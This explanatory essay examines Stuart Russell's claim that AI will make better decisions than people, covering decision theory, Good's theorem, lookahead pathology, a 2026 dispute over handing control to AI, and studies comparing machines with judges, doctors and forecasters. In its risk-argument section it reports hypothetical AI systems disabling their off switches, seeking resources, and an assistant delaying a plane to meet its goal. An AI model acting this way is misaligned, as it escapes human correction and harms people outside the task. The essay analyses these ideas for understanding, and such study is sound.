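# Will AI make better decisions than people, and does "smarter than a human" mean anything?

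## The claim that machines will make better decisions than people

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe start from the claim that computers will sooner or later make better decisions than people, in running a company or fighting a war as well as in playing chess. The reasons given are that a computer can take in more information than a person and work out the consequences of an action further ahead. This claim, the decision premise, becomes a warning rather than good news when it is combined with a second claim, that nobody knows how to tell a machine completely and correctly what people want. A machine that made better decisions than any person but pursued a slightly wrong goal might be very hard to stop.

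The clearest statements of the premise come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) began with a computer program's defeat of Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. He said that the real world is much bigger than the Go board and much less of it is visible, but choosing what to do in it is still a decision problem. He argued that machines could already look further ahead than humans in Go and, once they learned to read with understanding, would soon have read everything that people have ever written. With access to more information as well, he said, "they'll be able to make better decisions in the real world than we can."

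Russell has put forward the premise with varying confidence. In *AI: The Story So Far*, an undated set of lecture slides, he predicts flatly under the heading "Premise" that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans, "taking into account more information, looking further into the future". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he asks readers only to plan for the possibility that machines will far exceed the human capacity for decision making. He was more careful still in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), a recorded debate with a psychologist who doubts the whole idea. There he called it conceivable, and not necessarily plausible, that machines could exceed human decision making "across the board", and he expected superintelligent AI by the end of the century, later than most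 of his colleagues did. The weaker claim is enough for his purpose, because a serious possibility can justify preparation even if it is uncertain.

Most of the difficulty lies in extending machines' success at Go to everything else. In the Future of Life Institute debate, Russell said he thought researchers would start from a problem on which machines already make superhuman decisions, ask what makes it easy, and then remove the easy features while trying to keep the quality of the decisions. A Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, and has a couple of hundred legal moves on each of a couple of hundred turns. A person sees little of the world, has to learn its rules along the way, and makes far more choices. Russell counted about 600 muscles, each of which could in principle act about ten times a second. That is 6,000 tiny choices a second, or roughly 190 billion a year, so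 a ten-year plan involves nearly two trillion.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes how people plan over long periods without working out every muscle movement. They commit to a large goal, such as writing an essay, break it into smaller tasks, such as writing the introduction, and choose words and keystrokes only at the end. Russell still counted decision-making over long timescales among the abilities that would need a conceptual breakthrough. So in 2017, machines had shown a long planning horizon, meaning the ability to consider consequences far into the future, in games and hardly anywhere else. The part of the premise about information had more support. By 2022, language systems could process, in a few days, thousands of times more text than any human has ever read, although Russell thought their understanding of it was brittle.

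### Intelligence as success in achieving objectives

The premise that machines will make better decisions than people rests on a particular definition of intelligence. Russell calls a machine intelligent "to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives". An objective is whatever the decision-maker is trying to bring about, and it is the standard for judging its decisions.

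The idea is much older than computers. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In the seventeenth century the theologian Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty: one should average the values of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and pick the action with the highest average. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money in this sum with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person concerned. In modern notation the expected utility of an action *a* is

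$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

where *s* runs over the possible outcomes, *P* is the probability of each outcome given the action, and *U* is its utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency can be described as choosing the action that makes this number largest. One of the rules is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Someone who breaks it, and prefers C to A, will pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B and more again to get back to A, ending up poorer with the same thing in hand.

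AI researchers adopted this picture in what Russell calls the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. The designer of a route-finding program supplies a destination and a penalty for each stretch of road, and the program searches for the route with the lowest total penalty. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. The system then learns to act in a way that maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards. Control engineers and economists work in much the same way and also usually take the objective as given.

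This definition doesn't require a machine to be conscious or its objective to be a good one. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, from AI Impacts, quotes a comment by Russell that the main concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means the expected utility of the actions taken. He presumed that a human designer would specify the utility function. So a "better" decision, in the decision premise, is one that does more for the machine's actual objective, whether or not people would be pleased with it. Russell writes that AI researchers have worked on systems that are "better at making decisions", which differs from "making better decisions" if human and machine objectives diverge. This is presumably why the word "better" has an asterisk on his "Premise" slide.

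The definition also does not rank minds on a single scale. Russell rejects such a scale for machines because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. He does not expect AI to overtake human intelligence at a single moment. One can therefore accept the claim that machines will make better decisions than people without believing in anything like an IQ for machines, but one still needs some way to compare decisions.

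### Turing, Good and Bostrom

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, saw trouble here before Russell did. He told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. Russell reads this as a forecast about machines with fixed objectives that people had chosen badly. Turing also considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even if this kept the machines subservient, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Russell quoted that remark in the TED talk.

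In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

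The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) applied it to an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly every area, from dealing with other people to making wise choices and coming up with new ideas in science. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* redefined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

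A machine could make better decisions than people without meeting either definition. A system that planned better than every general and chief executive but was bad at poetry would fail Good's test, yet it would still make better decisions than people where control is at stake. In one respect, though, Bostrom's comparison with the best individual brains sets too low a standard. Humans defend their interests through armies, firms and governments, so a machine that beat any single person might still lose to an organisation. Russell accounts for this by defining general-purpose AI as AI that would quickly learn to perform well at any task that humans "or collections of humans" can do well.

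### The risk argument

Russell's case for concern, drawn together from his talks and essays, runs as follows.

1. AI systems will eventually make better decisions in the real world than people do, "better" meaning more effective at achieving the system's objective.
2. Designers give these systems fixed objectives, and nobody can specify completely and correctly what people want.
3. A system is more likely to achieve almost any objective if it keeps running and acquires more resources, so a capable system will take steps to do both.
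4. Therefore such systems will pursue things that people do not want, and people may be unable to stop them.

The decision premise is the first step in the argument. The second, that a machine may be given a purpose we don't really want, has a long history. In 1960, after watching an early program learn to play checkers better than its creator, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". King Midas made the same mistake when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Russell gave a smaller example in the TED talk, in which an imaginary digital assistant's owner has double-booked a wedding anniversary dinner and a meeting with the secretary-general. The assistant saves the dinner by arranging for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed.

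A longer list of goals may not help. In the Future of Life Institute debate, Russell pointed out that no list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody has ever had to choose it, yet plenty of people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. An optimiser can change anything the list omits. Russell added that under fairly general conditions it will push those features to extreme values, because doing so achieves slightly more of what is on the list.

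The third step applies even to a machine with no survival instinct. In his TED talk, Russell gave the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch improves its chances.

The harm a machine with a flawed mission can do depends on how much better than people it is at making decisions. Russell's example of a machine that falls short is HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose mission conflicts with the crew's interests. HAL is clever, but one of the astronauts outwits it and switches it off. If HAL had the same mission but made much better decisions, the story would end differently. Better decisions are also the reason to build such machines. Russell estimates that using general-purpose AI to give everyone on Earth a respectable living standard, which he sets at the 88th percentile in the United States,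 would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra income is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today.

Making good decisions does not by itself give a system power. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others, and a system with superb judgement but no means of acting on it would have little. The argument therefore assumes that people will connect such systems to things that matter, or that the systems will find ways to connect themselves. In the Future of Life Institute debate, Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubted the first assumption because he thought no engineer would give a machine control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it. Russell replied that testing misses faults even in simple products. Intel ran billions of trial calculations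 on its Pentium chip and still sold it with a fault in its arithmetic circuitry that gave wrong answers in some cases. This is a fair point about testing, but it does not show that anyone would hand over so much control.

Russell told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and would then either solve the problem or restrict further development. His remedy accepts the premise that machines will make better decisions than people but changes the second step of the argument. He wants machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Russell argues that such a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's attempt to do so is evidence that the machine is doing something wrong.

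### The critics and their objections

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. Russell's October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* quotes that essay and a remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thinks that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans would also understand the problems it was causing them. The disagreement over Brooks's remark is about the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

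In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker raised two separate objections to the idea of superintelligence. The first was about whether the word describes anything. He called superintelligence an obscure concept and said that in many discussions one could replace the word with "magic" or "miracle" and the sentence would read the same. The second was about how a superintelligent machine would behave. He said that a machine pursuing a single goal regardless of its other effects would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

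Objections of this sort often travel together, and they do not all fit together. If "smarter than a human" has no meaning, for instance, then "nobody can build anything much smarter than a human" has none either, so a critic who says both has to give up one of them or restate it. There are four distinct claims:

- The comparison is meaningless, because intelligence has many dimensions and no single order from less to more.
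- No intelligence is general, the human kind included, so there is no general ability for machines to have more of.
- Nobody can build anything far beyond humans, whatever the comparison means.
- A machine capable enough to do great harm would understand that it was doing harm, and would not carry on regardless.

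## What makes one decision better than another

On Russell's definition of intelligence, a decision is good if it does well on average at achieving the objective, given what the decision-maker could know at the time. A bad decision can still turn out well by luck, as when a driver runs a red light and gets home two minutes early.

Suppose an action, such as launching a product, is equally likely to gain or lose 100, while waiting gains and loses nothing. A test predicts the outcome correctly 80 percent of the time. Someone who acts after a positive result gains 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 on average, but still loses 100 one time in five. Acting after a negative result loses 60 on average, even though one time in five it gains 100.

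Luck averages out only slowly. If one person acts only after a positive test and another always acts without testing, the one who doesn't test does better one time in ten, worse four times in ten, and equally well otherwise. Over a hundred occasions, the one who tests is almost certain to be ahead, by about 3,000 on average. So a fair comparison of machines and people needs many decisions of the same kind, which are easy to collect for moves in a board game but very hard to collect for wars.

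### The value of information

One of Russell's two reasons for expecting machines to make better decisions is that they can use more information. The best support for this comes from I. J. Good, the statistician who predicted an intelligence explosion. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected utility.

The result answers a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. One probability of a win takes into account only that the champion jockey will ride, and another takes into account many other facts as well. On the theory Ayer was attacking, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so he asked why anyone should prefer the one based on more. Good's practical answer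 was that people who look at the evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as people who choose without looking. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner in 1931.

The product launch shows how the proof works. Each entry in the table is an option's average payoff when the test gives a particular result, multiplied by the chance of that result. For example, a positive result comes up half the time and makes acting worth 60, so the entry is 30.

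| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better option in each column | +30 | 0 | +30 |

Without the test, a person has to pick a whole row, and the best total is 0. With the test, the person can pick the better entry in each column, which gives 30. A perfect test would give 50, because the person would act half the time and win 100 each time. In general, a test that is right with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half, is worth 100*q* − 50.

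Good's proof is the same comparison for any number of options and results. Write *f*(*j*, *k*) for the entry in row *j* and column *k*. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side is the expected utility of choosing after the observation, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing before it. The left side cannot be smaller, because a person who has seen the result can still choose the same row in every column. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had proved the result before Good, explained that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

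An observation doesn't improve a decision if the same option is best whatever the observation shows. For example, if the launch paid +500 or −100, launching would be worth 0.2 × 500 − 0.8 × 100 = 20 even after a negative test result. The company would launch either way, so the test would be worthless. Similarly, reading more may not improve a decision beyond a certain point.

Good extended the argument to information that a person already has. Looking something up in one's own records is also an observation, so it is worth doing as long as it takes almost no time or effort. This gives computers an advantage, because they can search a library in the time a person takes to find the right shelf.

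### When more information does not help

According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), the main conditions of Good's theorem are that the information is free, that the probabilities of the possible states of the world do not depend on what the decision-maker does, and that the decision-maker follows through consistently on what he or she learns. There are also technical requirements on the probabilities themselves.

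The simplest way for the guarantee to fail is for the information to cost too much. A company that pays 35 for the 80 percent test averages −5, worse than if it had never considered the launch. Free information can also do harm. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first read a free plot summary that reveals the villain. Reading it would spoil the novel.

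Free information can also do harm when other people respond to it. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler discusses a game from the economist Martin Osborne in which the world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 2 can play safe or bet on either state. Player 1 can cooperate, which gives a payoff only if Player 2 plays safe, or withdraw for a sure payoff of 1. If neither player knows the state, Player 2 plays safe, Player 1 cooperates and each gets 2. If Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows she has, the outcome changes. Betting on the true state always gives Player 2 more than playing safe, so Player 1 expects nothing from cooperating and withdraws. Player 2 then gets at most 1.5, whereas she would have got 3 if she had learned the state in secret.

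Used-car markets can break down for a similar reason. Buyers who know that the dealer knows more may refuse to buy at all. People might likewise refuse to bargain with a machine if they knew it was much better informed.

A very cautious decision-maker can do badly even without an opponent. Wheeler would pay no more than 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup, and would sell it for no less than 90. Somebody with a range of probabilities like this, rather than a single one, might choose the option with the best worst-case expectation. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can make such a person worse off if they have to act on it, but not if they can plan to ignore it. Savage's freedom to ignore the observation is therefore essential, and a system that reacts automatically to every new input doesn't have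 it.

The condition that matters most when comparing machines with people is that the decision-maker's beliefs are roughly right. Good's theorem is about the utility a decision-maker expects, and those expectations may be wrong. Suppose a company trusts its test to be 80 percent accurate, but the market has changed and the test is now right only 40 percent of the time. The company expects to gain an average of 30 per decision but loses 10. A rival that knew the true figure could do the opposite of what the test indicated and gain 10. A machine that has taken in everything people have written has also taken in their mistakes, so it needs to judge well which sources to trust.

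### Looking further ahead

Russell's other reason is that machines can look further into the future. Suppose option A gives 10 now, while option B gives 25 later if a forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the forecast is right with probability *p*, B is worth 25*p* on average, which is more than 10 only if *p* is greater than 0.4.

A decision-maker who cannot see as far as B will take A and get 10. One who can see B and knows *p* will do at least as well, just as in Good's theorem. But one who thinks *p* is 0.6 when it is 0.3 will choose B, expecting 15, and get 7.5 on average, which is less than the short-sighted decision-maker gets.

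If later payoffs are discounted, the forecast has to be more likely to be right for B to be worth choosing. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, compounded annually, that probability must be at least 0.65 if B pays out in ten years. If B takes 19 years, it isn't worth choosing even if it is certain.

Errors also have more chances to build up in long plans. Suppose that B pays only if every step in a chain of predictions is right, and that each step is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. After eight steps *p* is 0.43 and B is still the better choice, but after nine it is 0.39 and A is better. B remains better for up to 17 steps if each is 95 percent reliable, and for up to 91 at 99 percent. Small improvements in reliability therefore make much longer plans worthwhile, which is a point in Russell's favour. Noticing and correcting mistakes along the way has the same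 effect, since correcting half the errors raises reliability from 90 percent to 95.

*Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes this problem in a program that plays the video game Pokémon and ranked 33rd in the world. For each extra turn the program looked ahead, it had to guess what the opponent would do, what the opponent was hiding and which random numbers would come up. The developers concluded that looking too far ahead made it play worse. The program still needed to look ahead, so they had to find the right number of turns.

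Chaos is a harder limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present grows roughly exponentially. If the error doubles every day, a forecaster who measures the starting conditions to one part in a million will have no useful forecast after about 20 days, because 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days. A more intelligent forecaster would gain no more days from the extra precision, but may find plans that do not depend on the details, such as putting a roof on a house without knowing next year's weather.

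### Searching deeper and playing worse

In the cases above, the decision-maker has a wrong model of the world or too little information about it. Looking ahead can also go wrong in a game where all the rules are known and nothing is hidden. The computer scientist Dana Nau discovered this around 1980 and called it pathology.

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, studied a game devised by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. Whoever moved last wins if that square is a 1. A program usually cannot search to the end of such a game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions there with a rule of thumb, and works backwards, assuming each player will choose the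 move with the best score. The natural rule of thumb here is to count the 1s.

Nau calculated how often the program would choose correctly when one move led to a forced win and the other to a forced loss. He then simulated a second game with the same moves but a board arranged so that similar positions tended to have similar prospects. The table gives the percentage of correct choices 14 moves from the end.

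| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Game with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1 | 87.7 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 92.2 |
| 8 | 56.2 | 95.9 |
| 12 | 50.1 | 98.1 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 |

In Pearl's game, searching 12 moves ahead was little better than tossing a coin. Searching one more move ahead made the program's play perfect, because it could then work out which side had a forced win. The rule of thumb became much more accurate towards the end of the game, so a loss of accuracy deeper in the game was not the problem. Nau's explanation was that in Pearl's game the strength of a position is unrelated to the strength of the positions beside it, whereas in chess a player with a strong position usually has several good continuations.

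Chess programs owe much of their success to deep search, so looking further ahead clearly doesn't normally make decisions worse. But in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where it does in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order.

Monte-Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, can also make worse decisions when it searches more. It spends more of its time on moves that have looked promising so far, while still trying others. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed that more search can hurt it in a family of artificial games. They proved this for games in which every alternative to the best move in a winning position throws away the win, even if the program evaluates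 each position perfectly. Their proof requires the program to explore far more than it normally would, but they also found the effect in experiments under a wide range of conditions. The games somewhat resemble chess. In about 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was winning.

These results mean that a longer search isn't necessarily better, and that success at Go is weaker evidence about other problems than it may seem. They don't show that machines will plan badly in the real world.

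### Simple rules that beat complicated ones

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has spent much of his career on cases where people do better by ignoring information. He and Henry Brighton collected many of them in a 2009 article, "Homo Heuristicus". One rule they discuss, take-the-best, is a way to guess which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. A person checks the clues in order of reliability, starting perhaps with whether each city is a capital, uses the first one that distinguishes the cities to decide, and ignores the rest.

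Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein had compared this simple rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 real-world problems. Regression was more accurate on the data used to fit it, with 77 percent correct against the rule's 75 percent, but the rule was more accurate on new data, with 71 percent against 68 percent.

Regression did worse because it had to estimate a weight for every clue from a limited sample, and some of the patterns it fitted were accidental. A simple rule makes cruder assumptions but is less affected by noise. Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias, the error from a method's assumptions, and variance, the error from the particular sample.

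None of this contradicts Good, because an ideal decision-maker would know how unreliable each estimate was and give the extra clues only as much weight as they deserved, possibly very little. Real people and programs have to work that out from the same limited data. The advantage of simple rules also tends to shrink as data accumulate. Gigerenzer's cases therefore give more reason to doubt that machines will excel at rare, unusual decisions than at common ones, and deciding whether to start a war is closer to the rare kind.

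### Whose objective?

So far the objective has been fixed. Now suppose that each launch in the earlier example also costs the people living near the company's factory 70, whether or not the product succeeds. With the 80 percent test, the company gains 30 per decision on average, while the neighbours lose 35 because the company launches half the time. The decisions are good for the company, but the two groups together lose an average of 5 per decision.

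A perfect test would make the company much better at making decisions, in Russell's sense. Its average gain would rise to 50 and the combined result would become positive, but the neighbours would still lose 35. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the neighbours' losses should count, which better forecasting cannot settle.

People sometimes do not know exactly what they want. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and prepare to fight over it. After thinking about what they need it for, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want. A machine that was excellent at winning such fights would have missed this better solution. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly broad conditions, it is better to pause and refine one's values before acting.

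### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether AI making better decisions would be a reason to hand it control. Mills (2026) covered the dispute for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said some employees had come to agree that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should.

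Mills described the argument that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Its supporters compare this with driving, which they say people should do much less, or not at all, if statistics show that driverless cars are safer. Mills also quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

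Rival executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier in the month that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

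On November 25, the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI system that governs society and one that completes a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

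The full post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduced, gives different reasons for the two cases. On government, Amodei noted that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but wrote that even if it were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thought the same argument applied word for word to government by AI.

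On particular tasks, he expected automation to save many lives, but saw reasons to limit it where it could cause serious job losses or where AI was building its own successors with too little supervision. He added that people may simply prefer to do some things themselves, even if a machine would do them better.

Amodei's distinction matches the difference between pursuing an objective and choosing one. Most people agree on what a good car journey is, so we can use accident statistics to tell whether a machine drives better than a person. But much of politics is disagreement about what to aim for, so there is no agreed measure of whether a machine decides better than a parliament. And if people value governing themselves, a policy is worse for them when a machine imposes it than when they vote for it.

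The line is harder to draw in practice. Mills pointed out that Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. That is closer to governing than to driving a car. People could also lose control one task at a time, without anybody deciding to give it up. Castro quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could still vote then, but they would understand little of what they were voting on.

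## How machine decisions have compared with human ones

Psychologists began comparing experts with mechanical rules long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies in which experts and simple formulas predicted the same things, such as whether a parolee would offend again. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They clearly outperformed the experts in nearly half the studies and did clearly worse in only eight.

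These results fit the decision premise, but not for Russell's reasons. The formulas had no more information than the experts and often had less, and the experts did worse relative to the formulas when they could also draw on an interview. A formula's main advantage is that it gives the same fact the same weight every time, whereas a psychologist may weigh it differently at different times of day.

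Meehl also saw that formulas would fail when the outcome depended on a fact their designers had not planned for. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and it is right in most weeks. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction.

### Judges and bail

Judges who decide whether to jail a defendant before trial are also predicting what the defendant will do if released. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* summarises a study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of such decisions in New York City. The researchers trained a model on past cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, which was the only legal ground for the decision in non-felony cases there.

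Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent failed to appear and 62.7 percent were arrested again. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, so these rates alone don't prove that the judges chose badly. A judge may have noticed something in court, such as a defendant's manner, and released only the safer people in the riskiest 1 percent.

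Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences in strictness between judges. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour is on record, and had the model choose which of them to jail as well. They then compared the results with those of stricter judges. The model needed to jail only 48.2 percent as many additional people for the same reduction in crime. In a simulation of the whole system, it could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime.

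The study compares predictions more than whole decisions. The researchers didn't consider whether the court should set bail instead, or how much. Judges may also care about things the model did not predict, such as whether the defendant is likely to hurt someone or will lose a job in jail. A judge who considers these things could disagree with the model without making a mistake.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who can override an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance, which suggests they overrode it too often. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information that it lacked.

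### Doctors and diagnosis

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent for the quality of their reasoning and the others scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But the test left out much of a doctor's work, because somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts.

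In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 published medical cases into diagnostic puzzles. Each began with a short description, and the doctor or machine then had to ask questions and order tests. The best system diagnosed 85.5 percent of the cases correctly, while a group of 21 experienced doctors averaged 20 percent. However, the doctors could not look anything up or consult a colleague, and the cases came from a journal series known for hard ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the system would compare with doctors in an ordinary clinic, where most patients have something common or nothing wrong at all.

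The Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI system in real clinics, with more than 100,000 women who came for breast screening. Radiologists using the system found 29 percent more cancers than pairs of radiologists working in the usual way, and did 44 percent less reading. In results published in January 2026, women in the AI group were also no more likely to develop a cancer between screenings. The trial is good evidence for using the system, but it doesn't show how the AI would have done by itself, because it compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't.

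A single accuracy figure can also mislead. A rule that catches more cases of a disease such as cancer usually raises more false alarms too, so whether it is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to frighten a healthy person.

### When people and machines decide together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, and there were more gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

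How well people and AI did together depended largely on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. The people could not tell when the AI was right, so they overruled it too often. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. People who know the subject well seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI.

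If a machine decides better than the person supervising it, supervision may make its decisions worse, and a company or an army that cares only about results will be tempted to remove the supervisor. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most gave people little time to learn the machine's weaknesses.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is closer to the decisions that worry Russell, because generals and ministers have to do it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a testable prediction about it in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can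 know.

Machine forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Accuracy is often measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

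The Forecasting Research Institute uses this measure in ForecastBench, a running test on yes-or-no questions. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which projected that language models would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

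It happened slightly sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked several systems level with the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, many of which concern one-off events and require more judgement.

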